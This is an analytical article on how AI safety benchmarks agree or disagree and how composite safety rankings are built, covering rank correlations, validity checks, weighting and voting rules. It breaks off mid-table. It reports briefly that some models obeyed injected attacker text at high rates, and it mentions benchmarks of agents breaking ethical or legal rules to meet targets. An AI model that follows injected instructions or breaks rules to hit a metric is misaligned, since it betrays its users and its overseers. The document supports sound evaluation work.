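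The benchmarks' rankings have little in common. R-Judge specificity had a rank correlation of 0.30 with InjecAgent robustness and 0.02 with AgentHarm safety, and the correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm was −0.33. The correlation of 0.30 is surprisingly low, because 414 of R-Judge's 569 original logs come from InjecAgent. But the two benchmarks test different tasks, and a model that spots an injection in another agent's log may still follow one itself. Shared test items are therefore a reason to check whether benchmarks are redundant, but don't prove that they are.

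Noise in the test items probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's items into two halves and correlated the models' scores on them. The correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99 on all three benchmarks, after a standard correction for the halves being shorter than the full test. Some SAEBench metrics failed this kind of check. However, each model ran only once per benchmark, and the check doesn't show whether a second run might have given different answers.

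### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, R-Judge specificity had a rank correlation of 0.02 with AgentHarm safety. Early in the audit, when Wang and colleagues had results for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, and it looked as if models that refused harmful tasks were also too quick to call harmless behaviour unsafe.

They then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of these sets, the correlation was at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven candidates correlate this strongly about 27% of the time, so chance alone could explain the original trade-off. Comparing more benchmarks makes such a chance correlation more likely. Four unrelated benchmarks form six pairs, and with seven models the probability that at least one pair correlates this strongly is roughly 85%.

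Small panels of models can also produce spurious correlations with capability. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was 0.85 for the first nine models but 0.16 for 20.

The same uncertainty affects any decision to drop a redundant metric. The table gives the approximate range in which 95% of observed rank correlations would fall, assuming the models are unrelated to one another.

| True correlation | With 7 models | With 18 models | With 100 models |
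|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.77 to 0.77 | −0.48 to 0.48 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.43 to 0.92 | 0.03 to 0.79 | 0.33 to 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 to 0.99 | 0.74 to 0.96 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

With seven models, two metrics that overlap only moderately could pass *BenchScope*'s redundancy threshold of 0.9, and two near-copies could look fairly distinct. Eighteen models are usually enough to distinguish near-copies from unrelated metrics, but not to estimate intermediate overlap with much precision. Similarities between related models make these estimates even less certain. The 18 models come from eight developers, and leaving out one developer at a time changes the correlation from 0.02 to values between −0.22 and 0.39.

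### Which scores ought to agree?

A low correlation between two metrics is a problem only if they are meant to measure the same thing. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two criteria that take this into account. A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other tests of the same construct, preferably ones that use a different method. It has *discriminant validity* if it agrees less with tests of other constructs, even those that use the same method. The second criterion guards against tests that agree only because they share the same errors.

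Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, applied this to five benchmarks of how chatbots respond to harmful requests. They ranked 13 open models separately for each category of harm. If a category such as fraud is a real construct, fraud rankings from different benchmarks should be more similar than one benchmark's rankings for fraud and for other harms.

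| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only four of the ten categories passed, and the widest margin was 0.03, for fraud. With 13 models, a margin that small is weak evidence either way. The gap for privacy is much harder to dismiss as chance, as are similar gaps for political campaigning and hate. The other categories failed partly because the benchmarks disagree about what counts as unsafe. One benchmark's scorer marked 97% of the responses to its own questions as unsafe, while the other four scorers marked between about 12% and 45% of the same responses. The high correlations in the last column could come from a shared scorer or from models that refuse one kind of harmful request also refusing others, and the study can't separate these explanations.

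Wang and colleagues' clearest case of convergence is between AgentHarm and their jailbreak test for chatbots, which uses StrongREJECT prompts. The formats differ, but both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. After adjustment for knowledge, as measured by MMLU and GPQA, their rank correlation across 19 models was 0.72. R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent robustness had correlations of only −0.11 and 0.21 with the jailbreak test, and AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. Campbell and Fiske would look for this pattern in a measure of compliance with harmful requests.

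The estimate of 0.72 is imprecise. Resampling whole developers gives a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and the correlation could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.78 depending on what they would have scored. OpenAI models helped grade both tests, although a Google grader gave nearly the same scores on the StrongREJECT prompts. Even if 0.72 is exactly right, neither test can replace the other, because that correlation leaves about half the variance in each unexplained.

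InjecAgent and AgentDojo both measure resistance to injection, so they were the other obvious pair for testing convergence. Only five models completed AgentDojo in the audit, too few to learn anything from the comparison.

Model rankings can disagree even within AgentDojo. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models twice, delivering the same malicious text through a different channel each time. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.10, barely above the 0 expected from two random rankings. Switching from one channel to the other raised the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the attacker from 9% to 75%, and lowered GPT-4.1's from 55% to 7%.

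### Safety and getting the job done

As a discriminant check, Wang and colleagues used 40 multi-step retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of how well agents complete ordinary work. Knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success on these tasks. They then tested whether any safety score predicted success after adjusting for knowledge.

| Safety score | Adjusted correlation with task success | 95% interval |
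|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | −0.62 to 0.41 |
| InjecAgent robustness | 0.16 | −0.28 to 0.62 |
| AgentHarm safety | −0.23 | −0.79 to 0.23 |

The study detected no link, but the intervals are so wide that a strong one could exist. With this many models, a true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for it to have an 80% chance of being detected.

The uncertainty matters most for AgentHarm. If the true correlation were −0.6, many of the models that look safe on it would be the ones that are bad at finishing tasks of any kind. The score would then measure low capability as well as refusal, and the way AgentHarm treats failed attempts already gives some reason to suspect this. AgentHarm's harmless counterpart tasks can be used to check directly, since a less capable model should fail those too.

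### Twelve newer models

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target.

Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model's ranks add up to the same total. W equals one minus the diversity that Zhang and Hardt calculated. For four unrelated rankings without ties, W averages 0.25. Li and colleagues found 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, and concluded that the rankings were no more alike than random ones.

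This may understate the agreement, because the AgentDojo column could be reversed. It gives GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an attack success rate of 100%. Li and colleagues calculated that rate as one minus the "security" score from the Inspect version of the benchmark. The documentation, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, contradicts itself in a single line, defining security as avoiding the attacker's goal but also equating it with the attack success rate. If the software records successful attacks, subtracting the score from one makes the safest models look the most vulnerable.

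Other results make a reversal plausible. With the Inspect version, attacks on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded only 8.5% of the time. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports a different injection test in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 9.5% or 12.5% of the time, depending on the software around the model. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded about 58% of the time in that test, which is still far from 100%. Li and colleagues defend their figures by noting that the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's workplaces, but the rankings would be just as similar if every workplace's scores were reversed.

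Recalculating W from the rounded scores of the 11 models with complete results gives about 0.15 with the AgentDojo column as published and 0.45 with it reversed. Most of the increase comes from Grok 4.20, which is the least safe model on the other three benchmarks and moves from safest to least safe on AgentDojo when the column is reversed. For the other ten models, W is 0.26 with the column reversed, about what unrelated rankings would give. So the benchmarks may agree about one very unsafe model, but there is little sign that they agree about the rest.

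InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to this comparison, because ten of the 12 models scored exactly zero on it. AgentDojo's standard attacks also separate models less well than they used to. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), first attempts at these attacks succeeded between 0% and 2.2% of the time against seven models, most of them newer. The rates ranged from 3.4% to 16.4% when the attacker aimed for a wrong result close to what the user had asked for.

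### Does low agreement rule out a single ranking?

Low agreement undermines one argument for a single safety ranking, namely that any reputable benchmark will do because they all reflect the same underlying safety. Wang and colleagues claim only this. They expected the four benchmarks to disagree because each tests different behaviour, and they don't think the disagreement makes any benchmark invalid. They also didn't test scores that combine several benchmarks.

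Someone who favours a single ranking could reply that disagreement between benchmarks is the best reason to combine their scores. An agent that handles requests and emails from strangers needs to resist both kinds of attack, and a developer who can deploy only one model has to decide how much weight to give each.

That is true, but the less the benchmarks agree, the more the result depends on the weights. InjecAgent and AgentHarm have a correlation of −0.33, so by the earlier formula no single score can have a correlation above 0.58 with both. In the table of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B is narrowly ahead of Mistral-Large when the three benchmarks count equally. Counting InjecAgent twice puts Mistral-Large ahead, with a mean rank of 11.3 against 13.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

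Reporting each score under its own name avoids this, and is the better default for these four benchmarks. A developer can then look first at the risk that the agent will face. But a name is only useful if tests that share it broadly agree. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a benchmark must meet this condition before it is used to make decisions. It tested 26 small models on five safety suites and found that rankings varied substantially on three and were steadier on the other two, partly because those two use shorter and simpler prompts. A developer can't predict a ranking from the label "privacy" or "resistance to injection" alone. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend publishing the grading model, its instructions and the threshold for "unsafe" with every score. Injection scores should also be published with the channel of attack.

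Li and colleagues go further and propose that the field settle on eight to ten benchmarks that cover all the main risks. This would make results easier to compare, but finding benchmarks that nearly duplicate each other would take many more models than their study had. With 12 models, four or five of the 45 pairs among ten benchmarks would have a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value by chance, even if all ten were unrelated.

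## Composite safety scores: scales, weights and trade-offs

When safety benchmarks rank models differently, the overall order depends heavily on how a publisher combines their scores. Four published safety rankings each use a different rule. One measures a model's distance from a perfect score, one takes a plain average, one compares the model's rate of unsafe answers with a reference system's, and one averages letter grades from experts. Rules like these can rank two models in opposite orders even when they start from the same scores.

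### Distance from a perfect score

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, describe a ranking of language models by safety and capability together. Its first release covered 26 models and drew on 57 safety datasets, from openly harmful requests to harmless ones that an oversensitive model might refuse. Each model gets a capability score x and a safety score y, both between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

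simple average = (x + y)/2

root mean square = √((x² + y²)/2)

distance to the ideal = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2)

They chose the third, which scores a model by its distance from the ideal point (1, 1), where both scores are perfect. Models closer to that point score higher.

Suppose model A scores 0.9 for capability and 0.2 for safety, and model B scores 0.5 for both (both models are invented). A falls short of the ideal score of 1 by 0.1 and 0.8. The squares of these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.64, their average is 0.325, and the square root of that is 0.570. Subtracting this from 1 gives A a composite score of 0.430. The table also includes the geometric mean, a common alternative that Libra-Leaderboard doesn't use.

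| Rule | A (0.9, 0.2) | B (0.5, 0.5) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.550 | 0.500 | A |
| Root mean square | 0.652 | 0.500 | A |
| Distance to the ideal | 0.430 | 0.500 | B |
| Geometric mean, √(xy) | 0.424 | 0.500 | B |

Squaring makes one large shortfall lower the score more than two medium ones, so under the distance rule a model gains more by improving its weaker side. If A's developers raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.3, its score rises to 0.500, which ties it with B. If they instead raise its capability from 0.9 to 1.0, its score only reaches 0.434. A small gain in capability x raises the score (1 − x)/(1 − y) times as much as the same gain in safety y, which for A is one eighth as much.

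The rule limits, but doesn't eliminate, how much a high score on one measure can offset a low score on the other. A model with perfect capability and no safety scores 0.293, the same as a model that scores 0.293 on both. The rule also treats capability and safety symmetrically, so a very safe but weak model (0.2, 0.9) gets the same 0.430 as A. That may suit someone looking for a good all-round model, but the result isn't a safety ranking in the ordinary sense.

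### Three other published rankings

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from the Stanford group behind the other HELM leaderboards, uses the simplest rule, which is to take the mean of five benchmark scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means safer. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain harmful requests, and those in SimpleSafetyTests are deliberately blunt. Anthropic Red Team uses attacks from earlier attempts to provoke bad behaviour. XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and BBQ asks multiple-choice questions that test for social bias. The same two language models grade every benchmark except BBQ, so a grader's mistakes can affect four of the five scores. The leaderboard also feeds into the AI Safety Index described below.

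AILuminate tests chatbots with 12,000 private prompts per language in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. Its publisher, the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each system one of five grades based on how often its answers break the rules:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
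| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses as its reference a composite of the two safest small open models it tested, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Systems receive an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. The page bases grades on the percentage of violating responses and doesn't specify how the hazards are combined, but the overall grade appears to pool all the responses.

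The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies instead of individual models. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and existential safety. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for A+ to 0 for F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+) and Mistral last with 0.33 (F).

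Within a domain, each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, rather than following a formula. Experts can therefore use judgement that a formula can't capture, such as ignoring a benchmark that no longer distinguishes between companies. But the individual grades are confidential and outsiders can't recover the weights. The institute acknowledges a tension between experts' discretion and consistency.

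### What kind of number is a score?

Which of these averages makes sense depends on what the numbers represent. Measurement theory classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning.

On an *ordinal scale*, only the order counts. Letter grades are ordinal, because a B is better than a C but the step between them needn't equal the step from B to A. On an *interval scale*, equal differences mean the same thing, but the zero is arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is the usual example, and converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, as length does, so changing units only means multiplying by a positive number, as in converting metres to feet.

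An average is meaningful for ranking if harmless changes of this kind can't alter the order. The arithmetic mean meets this condition for interval scales that share a unit, because adding a constant to one metric raises every model's total equally. But rescaling only one metric can change which model ranks first. If safety runs from 0 to 10 while capability stays between 0 and 1, A's mean becomes 1.45 and B's becomes 2.75, so B now ranks above A.

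The geometric mean has the opposite strengths. Multiplying both safety scores by ten multiplies both models' geometric means by √10, so A's mean stays at 85% of B's. The metrics therefore don't need a common unit, but each needs a true zero, because adding a constant can change the ranking. Adding 1 to all four original scores reverses the order, giving A a geometric mean of 1.51 and B 1.50.

This causes a practical problem in safety, where researchers report the same result as either a success rate or a failure rate. A's failure rates are 0.1 and 0.8, so their geometric mean is 0.28, while B's is 0.50. Lower is better for failure rates, so A wins, although it lost when the same formula used success rates. The arithmetic mean favours A either way. Libra-Leaderboard's chosen formula is one minus the root mean square of the failure rates, so it uses the root mean square for failures, although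 Li and colleagues rejected that average for successes.

| Rule | What the scores need |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Equal steps and a common unit |
| Geometric mean | A true zero on every metric |
| Distance to an ideal | A common unit and a meaningful perfect score |
| Worst score | A shared standard for comparing levels across metrics |
| Separate minimum thresholds | An order within each metric |

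AILuminate measures the percentage of unsafe answers, which has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one system produces three times as many as another. It is less clear whether equal differences in that percentage mean equal differences in safety. A plain mean gives equal weight to an improvement from 98% to 99% safe answers and one from 50% to 51%, although the first halves the number of unsafe answers and the second removes only one in fifty.

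The AI Safety Index averages letter grades, which are ordinal, as if they were on an interval scale. On the usual US scale, D− is worth 0.7, so the step from F to D− is more than twice the step from D− to D. Suppose one company gets an F and a B in two domains and another gets a D− and a C+. Both average 1.5, but if all the steps between grades were equal, the first company would rank higher. The right spacing depends on how much worse an F is than a D−, which evidence about the companies can't settle.

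### Rescaling by the best and worst model

When metrics have different units, publishers often rescale them first. *Min-max scaling* gives the worst candidate on each metric 0 and the best 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

With only A and B in the table, A becomes (1, 0) and B becomes (0, 1). They tie under every rule in the first table because dividing by the range turns both A's 0.4 lead in capability and B's 0.3 lead in safety into a lead of 1.

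Now add a third model, C, which is worse than both overall. The result depends on where C is weak.

| Model added | A after scaling | B after scaling | C after scaling | Means of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = (0.0, 0.3) | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.56, 1.00) | (0.00, 0.33) | 0.50, 0.78, 0.17 |
| C = (0.5, 0.0) | (1.00, 0.40) | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.00, 0.00) | 0.70, 0.50, 0.00 |

C comes last both times, but B wins in the first case and A in the second. In the first case, C has no capability, which stretches the capability range from 0.4 to 0.9 and shrinks A's scaled lead to 0.44. In the second, C has no safety, which shrinks B's scaled safety lead to 0.60. Libra-Leaderboard's distance rule would pick the same winners after this scaling. So even a rule that uses the scores themselves can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, as mean win rate does.

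Fixing the ends of the scale in advance avoids this. HELM Safety does so, and the worst model on a benchmark therefore doesn't automatically get 0. AILuminate's grades depend on other models, but only on the two in the reference. It divides every system's violations by the same number, so a safer reference could lower many grades but couldn't put a worse system above a better one.

### When a good score offsets a dangerous one

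*Compensation* means that a high score on one metric makes up for a low score on another. In a simple average of A's scores, each extra point of capability offsets one lost point of safety. Weighting the metrics changes how much capability it takes to offset a lost point of safety, but still allows compensation.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to test AI agents under attack. For most types of attack, 60% of the score measures whether the agent avoided harm, 20% whether it recognised the danger and 20% whether it finished the user's legitimate task. An agent that prevents none of the harm can therefore score up to 0.4 out of 1 if it recognises the danger and finishes the task, while one that prevents half of the harm but scores zero on the other two measures gets 0.3. The first case is extreme, because the score for recognising danger also rewards defensive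 action. The paper also reports the three scores separately, so readers can see whether an agent earned its points by preventing harm.

Pooling answers also lets good results on some hazards offset bad results on another. Suppose AILuminate had 1,000 prompts for each of its 12 hazards and the reference broke the rules in 2% of its answers on every hazard, which is 20 violations per hazard and 240 in total. A system with 70 violations on indiscriminate weapons and three on each of the other hazards would have 103. That is 0.43 times the reference's total, which earns a Very Good overall if the grade pools all the answers. On weapons alone, the system would have 3.5 times as many violations as the reference, which earns a Poor. MLCommons publishes grades for each hazard, so a reader who checks them would see the Poor grade on weapons.

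One alternative is a minimum threshold. If every model must score at least 0.4 for safety, A is excluded no matter how capable it is, and the ranking covers only the models that pass. This fits cases where no benefit would justify the risk, but a model at 0.39 fails while one at 0.40 passes, even if the test can't reliably tell them apart.

Another option is to rank models by their worst score, which gives A 0.2 and B 0.5. Adding an exact copy of a metric doesn't change the minimum, but adding a noisy copy can lower it. If a model has the same true score on five metrics, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, its lowest measured score will be about 0.06 too low on average. Models that took more tests would therefore be at a disadvantage. The rule also ignores improvements outside a model's weakest area.

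If the AI Safety Index graded each company by its worst domain, most of the ranking would disappear. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would get an F because they each failed existential safety. Meta would no longer rank above Mistral, although Meta's other domain grades run from D− to C− and Mistral failed four of its other five. Averaging preserves those differences, but Meta's overall D+ doesn't show that it failed existential safety, the domain about the most extreme risks.

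Grades can keep readers from making too much of tiny score differences, but they can also exaggerate small differences at grade boundaries and hide larger ones within a grade. OpenAI scored 2.31 (C+) in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and 2.28 (C) in the Summer 2026 edition. Google DeepMind's score fell further, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. AILuminate's "Good" grade covers systems with 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, so one Good system may produce nearly three times as many unsafe answers as another.

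### Stated weight and actual influence

A metric's weight in the formula doesn't say how much it affects the ranking. If every model gets 0.97 on a benchmark, that benchmark changes no positions, even if it has half the weight. For a weighted total, a simple measure of influence is

influence of a metric = weight × covariance of the metric with the total / variance of the total

These shares add up to 100% across all the metrics. A metric has more influence if its scores vary more or if they rise and fall with those of other metrics in the total.

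HELM Safety shows the effect of unequal variation. An indicator sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists HELM Safety results for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table's last column is calculated here from those scores.

| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score | Stated weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40 to 0.98 | 20% | 82% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92 to 1.00 | 20% | 9% |
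| BBQ | 0.93 to 0.99 | 20% | 5% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.96 to 1.00 | 20% | 4% |
| XSTest | 0.95 to 0.99 | 20% | under 1% |

HarmBench alone puts 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as the five-benchmark average. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which are 0.01 apart on HarmBench. Six models are a small sample, but a larger one suggests the same thing. The Stanford AIMS catalogue entries *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest* each cover 81 models and mark the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the leading models well.

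This is reasonable if a point on HarmBench matters as much as a point on XSTest, because the benchmark on which models really differ should then determine the order. It is misleading only if readers take "the average of five benchmarks" to mean that five kinds of safety influenced the result. Min-max scaling would spread the influence more evenly and keep the order of these six models, but it would nearly erase Claude's lead over Gemini, mostly by magnifying differences of a few hundredths that could be noise.

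A saturated benchmark can still be useful as a threshold. SimpleSafetyTests contains requests that any safe model should refuse, so Grok-4's 0.92 on it is more worrying than the same score on a hard test. But the missing 0.08 lowers Grok-4's average by only 0.016, and a model that failed SimpleSafetyTests completely could still score 0.8 overall.

Correlation between metrics also changes how much each one influences the composite score, even when they are all on the same scale. Suppose three metrics have equal weights and equal variances, two of them correlate at 0.928, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The two correlated metrics each have 40% of the influence, and the third has 21%. If the correlated pair splits one metric's weight, giving weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the pair has 49% of the influence and the third metric has 51%.

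The figure of 0.928 comes from *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026). Its framework concerns reasoning, not safety, but it is a rare case where developers say they lowered a weight because of redundancy. The framework scores seven models on six metrics, including correctness, consistency (whether the model gives the same answer three times) and local coherence (whether consecutive sentences avoid contradicting each other). Users can choose among seven sets of weights. The set that prioritises accuracy gives correctness a weight of 0.50 and consistency only 0.10 because, Şenol and colleagues explain, weighting the two about equally would mostly count one signal twice.

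The developers' reasoning is sound, but their adjustment still gives correctness and consistency 0.60 of the weight between them, compared with 0.33 when all six metrics count equally. In a calculation from the seven models' scores, the pair has about 80% of the influence. Because the two metrics are near-copies, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the ranking. To stop counting the signal twice, the developers would need to limit the pair's combined weight.

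With equal weights, the four metrics in this framework that depend on the model's final answers (correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency) together have 98% of the influence, rather than the 67% that their weights suggest. Local coherence, which Şenol and colleagues consider the most independent of the six metrics, has an influence of −4%, meaning that models with higher totals tended to score lower on it. The metric that adds the most new information therefore barely affects the ranking. This helps explain why six of the seven sets of weights rank the models identically.

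The overlap between consistency and correctness came partly from the scoring method. At first, the framework counted two answers as consistent only if their full text matched, so a model that phrased a correct answer in two ways looked inconsistent. After the developers switched to comparing only the extracted answers, consistency closely tracked correctness. A correlation calculated before that change would have been a misleading basis for setting the weights.

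### When some of the scores are guesses

A composite score needs a value for every system on every metric, but public evidence on safety has many gaps. For example, AILuminate's results page lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be left out. Other publishers fill the gaps with estimates, which can be hard to see in the composite.

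In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) assembled public evidence on ten models across seven indicators and marked 13 of the 70 values as estimates. Their composite safety score averages the six indicators other than capability. GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 have no estimated values, while Grok 4 has five, four of which count toward its safety score.

Grok 4's composite is 0.475, which would put it seventh. If all four of those estimates were 0.1 too high, its score would be 0.408 and it would come last. If they were all 0.1 too low, it would score 0.542 and come sixth. Every place in the bottom half of the ranking therefore depends on how accurate the estimates for this one model are.

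Even the count of 13 depends on the definition. A second table in *EvalSafetyGap* classifies the evidence by source and labels 27 cells as estimated. Only two of the ten models have a directly reported result for attackers who get 100 attempts, even though results on that indicator vary widely between models. Ulurmak and Kurban decline to use their table as a ranking and recommend keeping capability, behaviour and disclosure separate. Their figures support this separation. The average composite score is 0.16 higher for models that only their providers control than for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. More than half of that gap comes from the two indicators for transparency and auditability, which describe what a company publishes rather than how its model behaves.

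### Indexes and scales

Whether it makes sense to average disclosure with behaviour depends on what the total is supposed to represent. Measurement theorists distinguish *reflective* scales from *formative* indices. In a reflective scale, every part reflects the same underlying trait. Several thermometers in one room all measure the same temperature, so they should agree, and removing one loses some precision but doesn't change what the rest measure. In a formative index, the parts together define the total. Someone's total debt, for example, is the sum of their mortgage, car loan and credit card balances. These needn't correlate, and leaving one out gives the wrong total, however well the others predict the missing balance.

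Redundancy means different things for reflective scales and formative indexes. In a reflective scale, a high correlation between metrics is initially a good sign, because metrics that reflect the same trait should correlate. A metric is redundant if it shares the others' errors as well as the trait, since it then adds no precision. In a formative index, a part is redundant if it counts content that another part already counts, and correlation is little help in deciding whether it belongs. Companies with good whistleblower policies may also run good bug bounties, but an index of responsible conduct might need both, since one doesn't replace the other.

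The AI Safety Index is mostly formative. Watermarking, military contracts and whistleblower protection don't all reflect a single trait, and removing them would change what the index measures. Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which counts toward the total only because the institute decided that answering is part of being open.

But it also contains parts that look reflective. The domain on current harms includes HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, another Stanford benchmark of responses to harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists AIR-Bench scores in a separate sheet. For the six models in both sheets, the two overall scores correlate at 0.98. Because the benchmarks agree so closely and test such similar behaviour, they are better treated as two measurements of one thing. An expert who counted them separately in a company's favour would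 give that one thing double weight.

A designer who treats a formative index as reflective may drop the biological weapons test because it correlates with ordinary refusals, or the privacy test because it doesn't correlate with anything else. Treating a reflective scale as formative may instead lead the designer to keep adding reworded refusal tests, believing that each one measures something new.

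### How statisticians check a composite

Economists and statisticians faced these problems long before AI leaderboards existed, when they ranked countries by competitiveness, health or environmental policy. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its procedure starts with defining what the index should measure, then moves on to selecting data, handling missing values, analysing correlations, rescaling, setting weights and choosing the final formula. Publishers of safety rankings could adopt most of this procedure without changing their tests.

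The handbook recommends examining correlations before setting weights. It warns that combining highly correlated indicators can count the same thing twice, and suggests either choosing indicators with low correlations or giving correlated ones less weight. It offers no universal cut-off, because measures of related things nearly always correlate to some extent. It also cautions that weights derived purely from correlations correct for overlap but don't reflect each indicator's importance. For example, HELM Safety's designers could use correlations to check whether two benchmarks overlap, but not to decide whether bias matters more than fraud.

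Designers usually handle known overlap by averaging related indicators within groups and then assigning weights to the groups. The AI Safety Index groups its indicators into six domains and gives each domain one sixth of the weight, although existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If experts weighted indicators equally within each domain, one indicator of existential safety would have 4.2% of the total weight and one of information sharing 1.7%. When the institute added two indicators to current harms in 2026, that domain's weight didn't grow. A plain average of all 37 indicators would have given information sharing 27% of the weight and existential safety 11%.

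Grouping solves the counting problem only if the groups are right. Putting watermarking in its own domain would raise its weight from 1/54 (a ninth of a sixth) to 1/7, a nearly eightfold increase, even if nobody had decided that it was more important. A publisher should therefore justify the groups by what their members measure, and check that the result holds under other reasonable groupings.

The last step is *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst repeats the calculation with other defensible choices and records how the ranking changes. *BenchScope* did a simple version by applying random weights to the Open LLM Leaderboard. The handbook varies several choices together, such as the weights, the formula, the method for filling gaps and which indicators to include. Each candidate then gets a range of ranks, and the analyst can calculate which choice causes most of the variation.

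Let w be the weight on capability. Model A's weighted arithmetic mean is 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), which exceeds model B's 0.5 when w is above 0.43. With a weighted geometric mean, A beats B only when w is above 0.61. Suppose any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable. A then wins for 86% of the weights under the arithmetic mean and for none under the geometric mean. If both means are equally likely to be right, A wins 43% of the time.

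To measure how much each choice affects the ranking, treat the result as 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. Its variance is 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.245. The average result is 0.86 under the arithmetic mean and 0 under the other, and the variance between these averages is 0.184, or 75% of the total. The weight, averaged over the two means, accounts for only 12.5%. The remaining 12.5% comes from the interaction between the two choices, because the weight matters only under the arithmetic mean. A committee choosing between A and B should therefore spend much more time on whether high capability may compensate for low safety than on whether capability deserves 45% or 55% of the weight.

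## Voting rules and metric selection: what they do about duplicate metrics

Researchers have proposed many voting rules for benchmarks, partly to avoid adding up scores in different units. Some of these rules come with a guarantee about clones, which usually covers duplicate models rather than duplicate metrics.

The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced *independence of clones* in 1987. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them with no other candidate in between. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a clone of one candidate neither helps nor hurts the others. On a leaderboard, the metrics act as voters and the models as candidates, so the property covers a developer who submits five versions of one model. It doesn't cover duplicate metrics, because three near-identical refusal tests act as three voters who always agree, and an election normally counts all three votes.

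### Copying a metric under four rules

Suppose five metrics rank three invented models as follows.

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | B | C | A |
| Truthfulness | A | B | C |
| Privacy | A | C | B |
| Jailbreak resistance | B | A | C |
| Fairness | C | A | B |

No two metrics give the same order. A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by three metrics to two. Four common rules turn this into a ranking:

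- *Borda*, the points version of mean rank, gives A 6 points, B 5 and C 4.
- *Copeland* takes the number of models that a model beats by majority and subtracts the number that beat it. A gets 2, B gets 0 and C gets −2.
- *Kemeny* checks every possible final order. For each pair of models in an order, it counts the metrics that rank the pair the other way, then picks the order with the lowest total. The order A, B, C has two disagreements on each of its three pairs, for a total of 6. The other five orders have between 7 and 9.
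- *Minimax* looks at each model's heaviest defeat, measured by the number of metrics that favour the opponent. A has no defeats, while B and C each lose by three metrics at worst.

With two exact copies of the refusal test added, B beats A by four metrics to three, C beats A by four to three, and B beats C by five to two.

| Rule | Five metrics | Seven metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | A 6, B 5, C 4 | B 9, A and C 6 |
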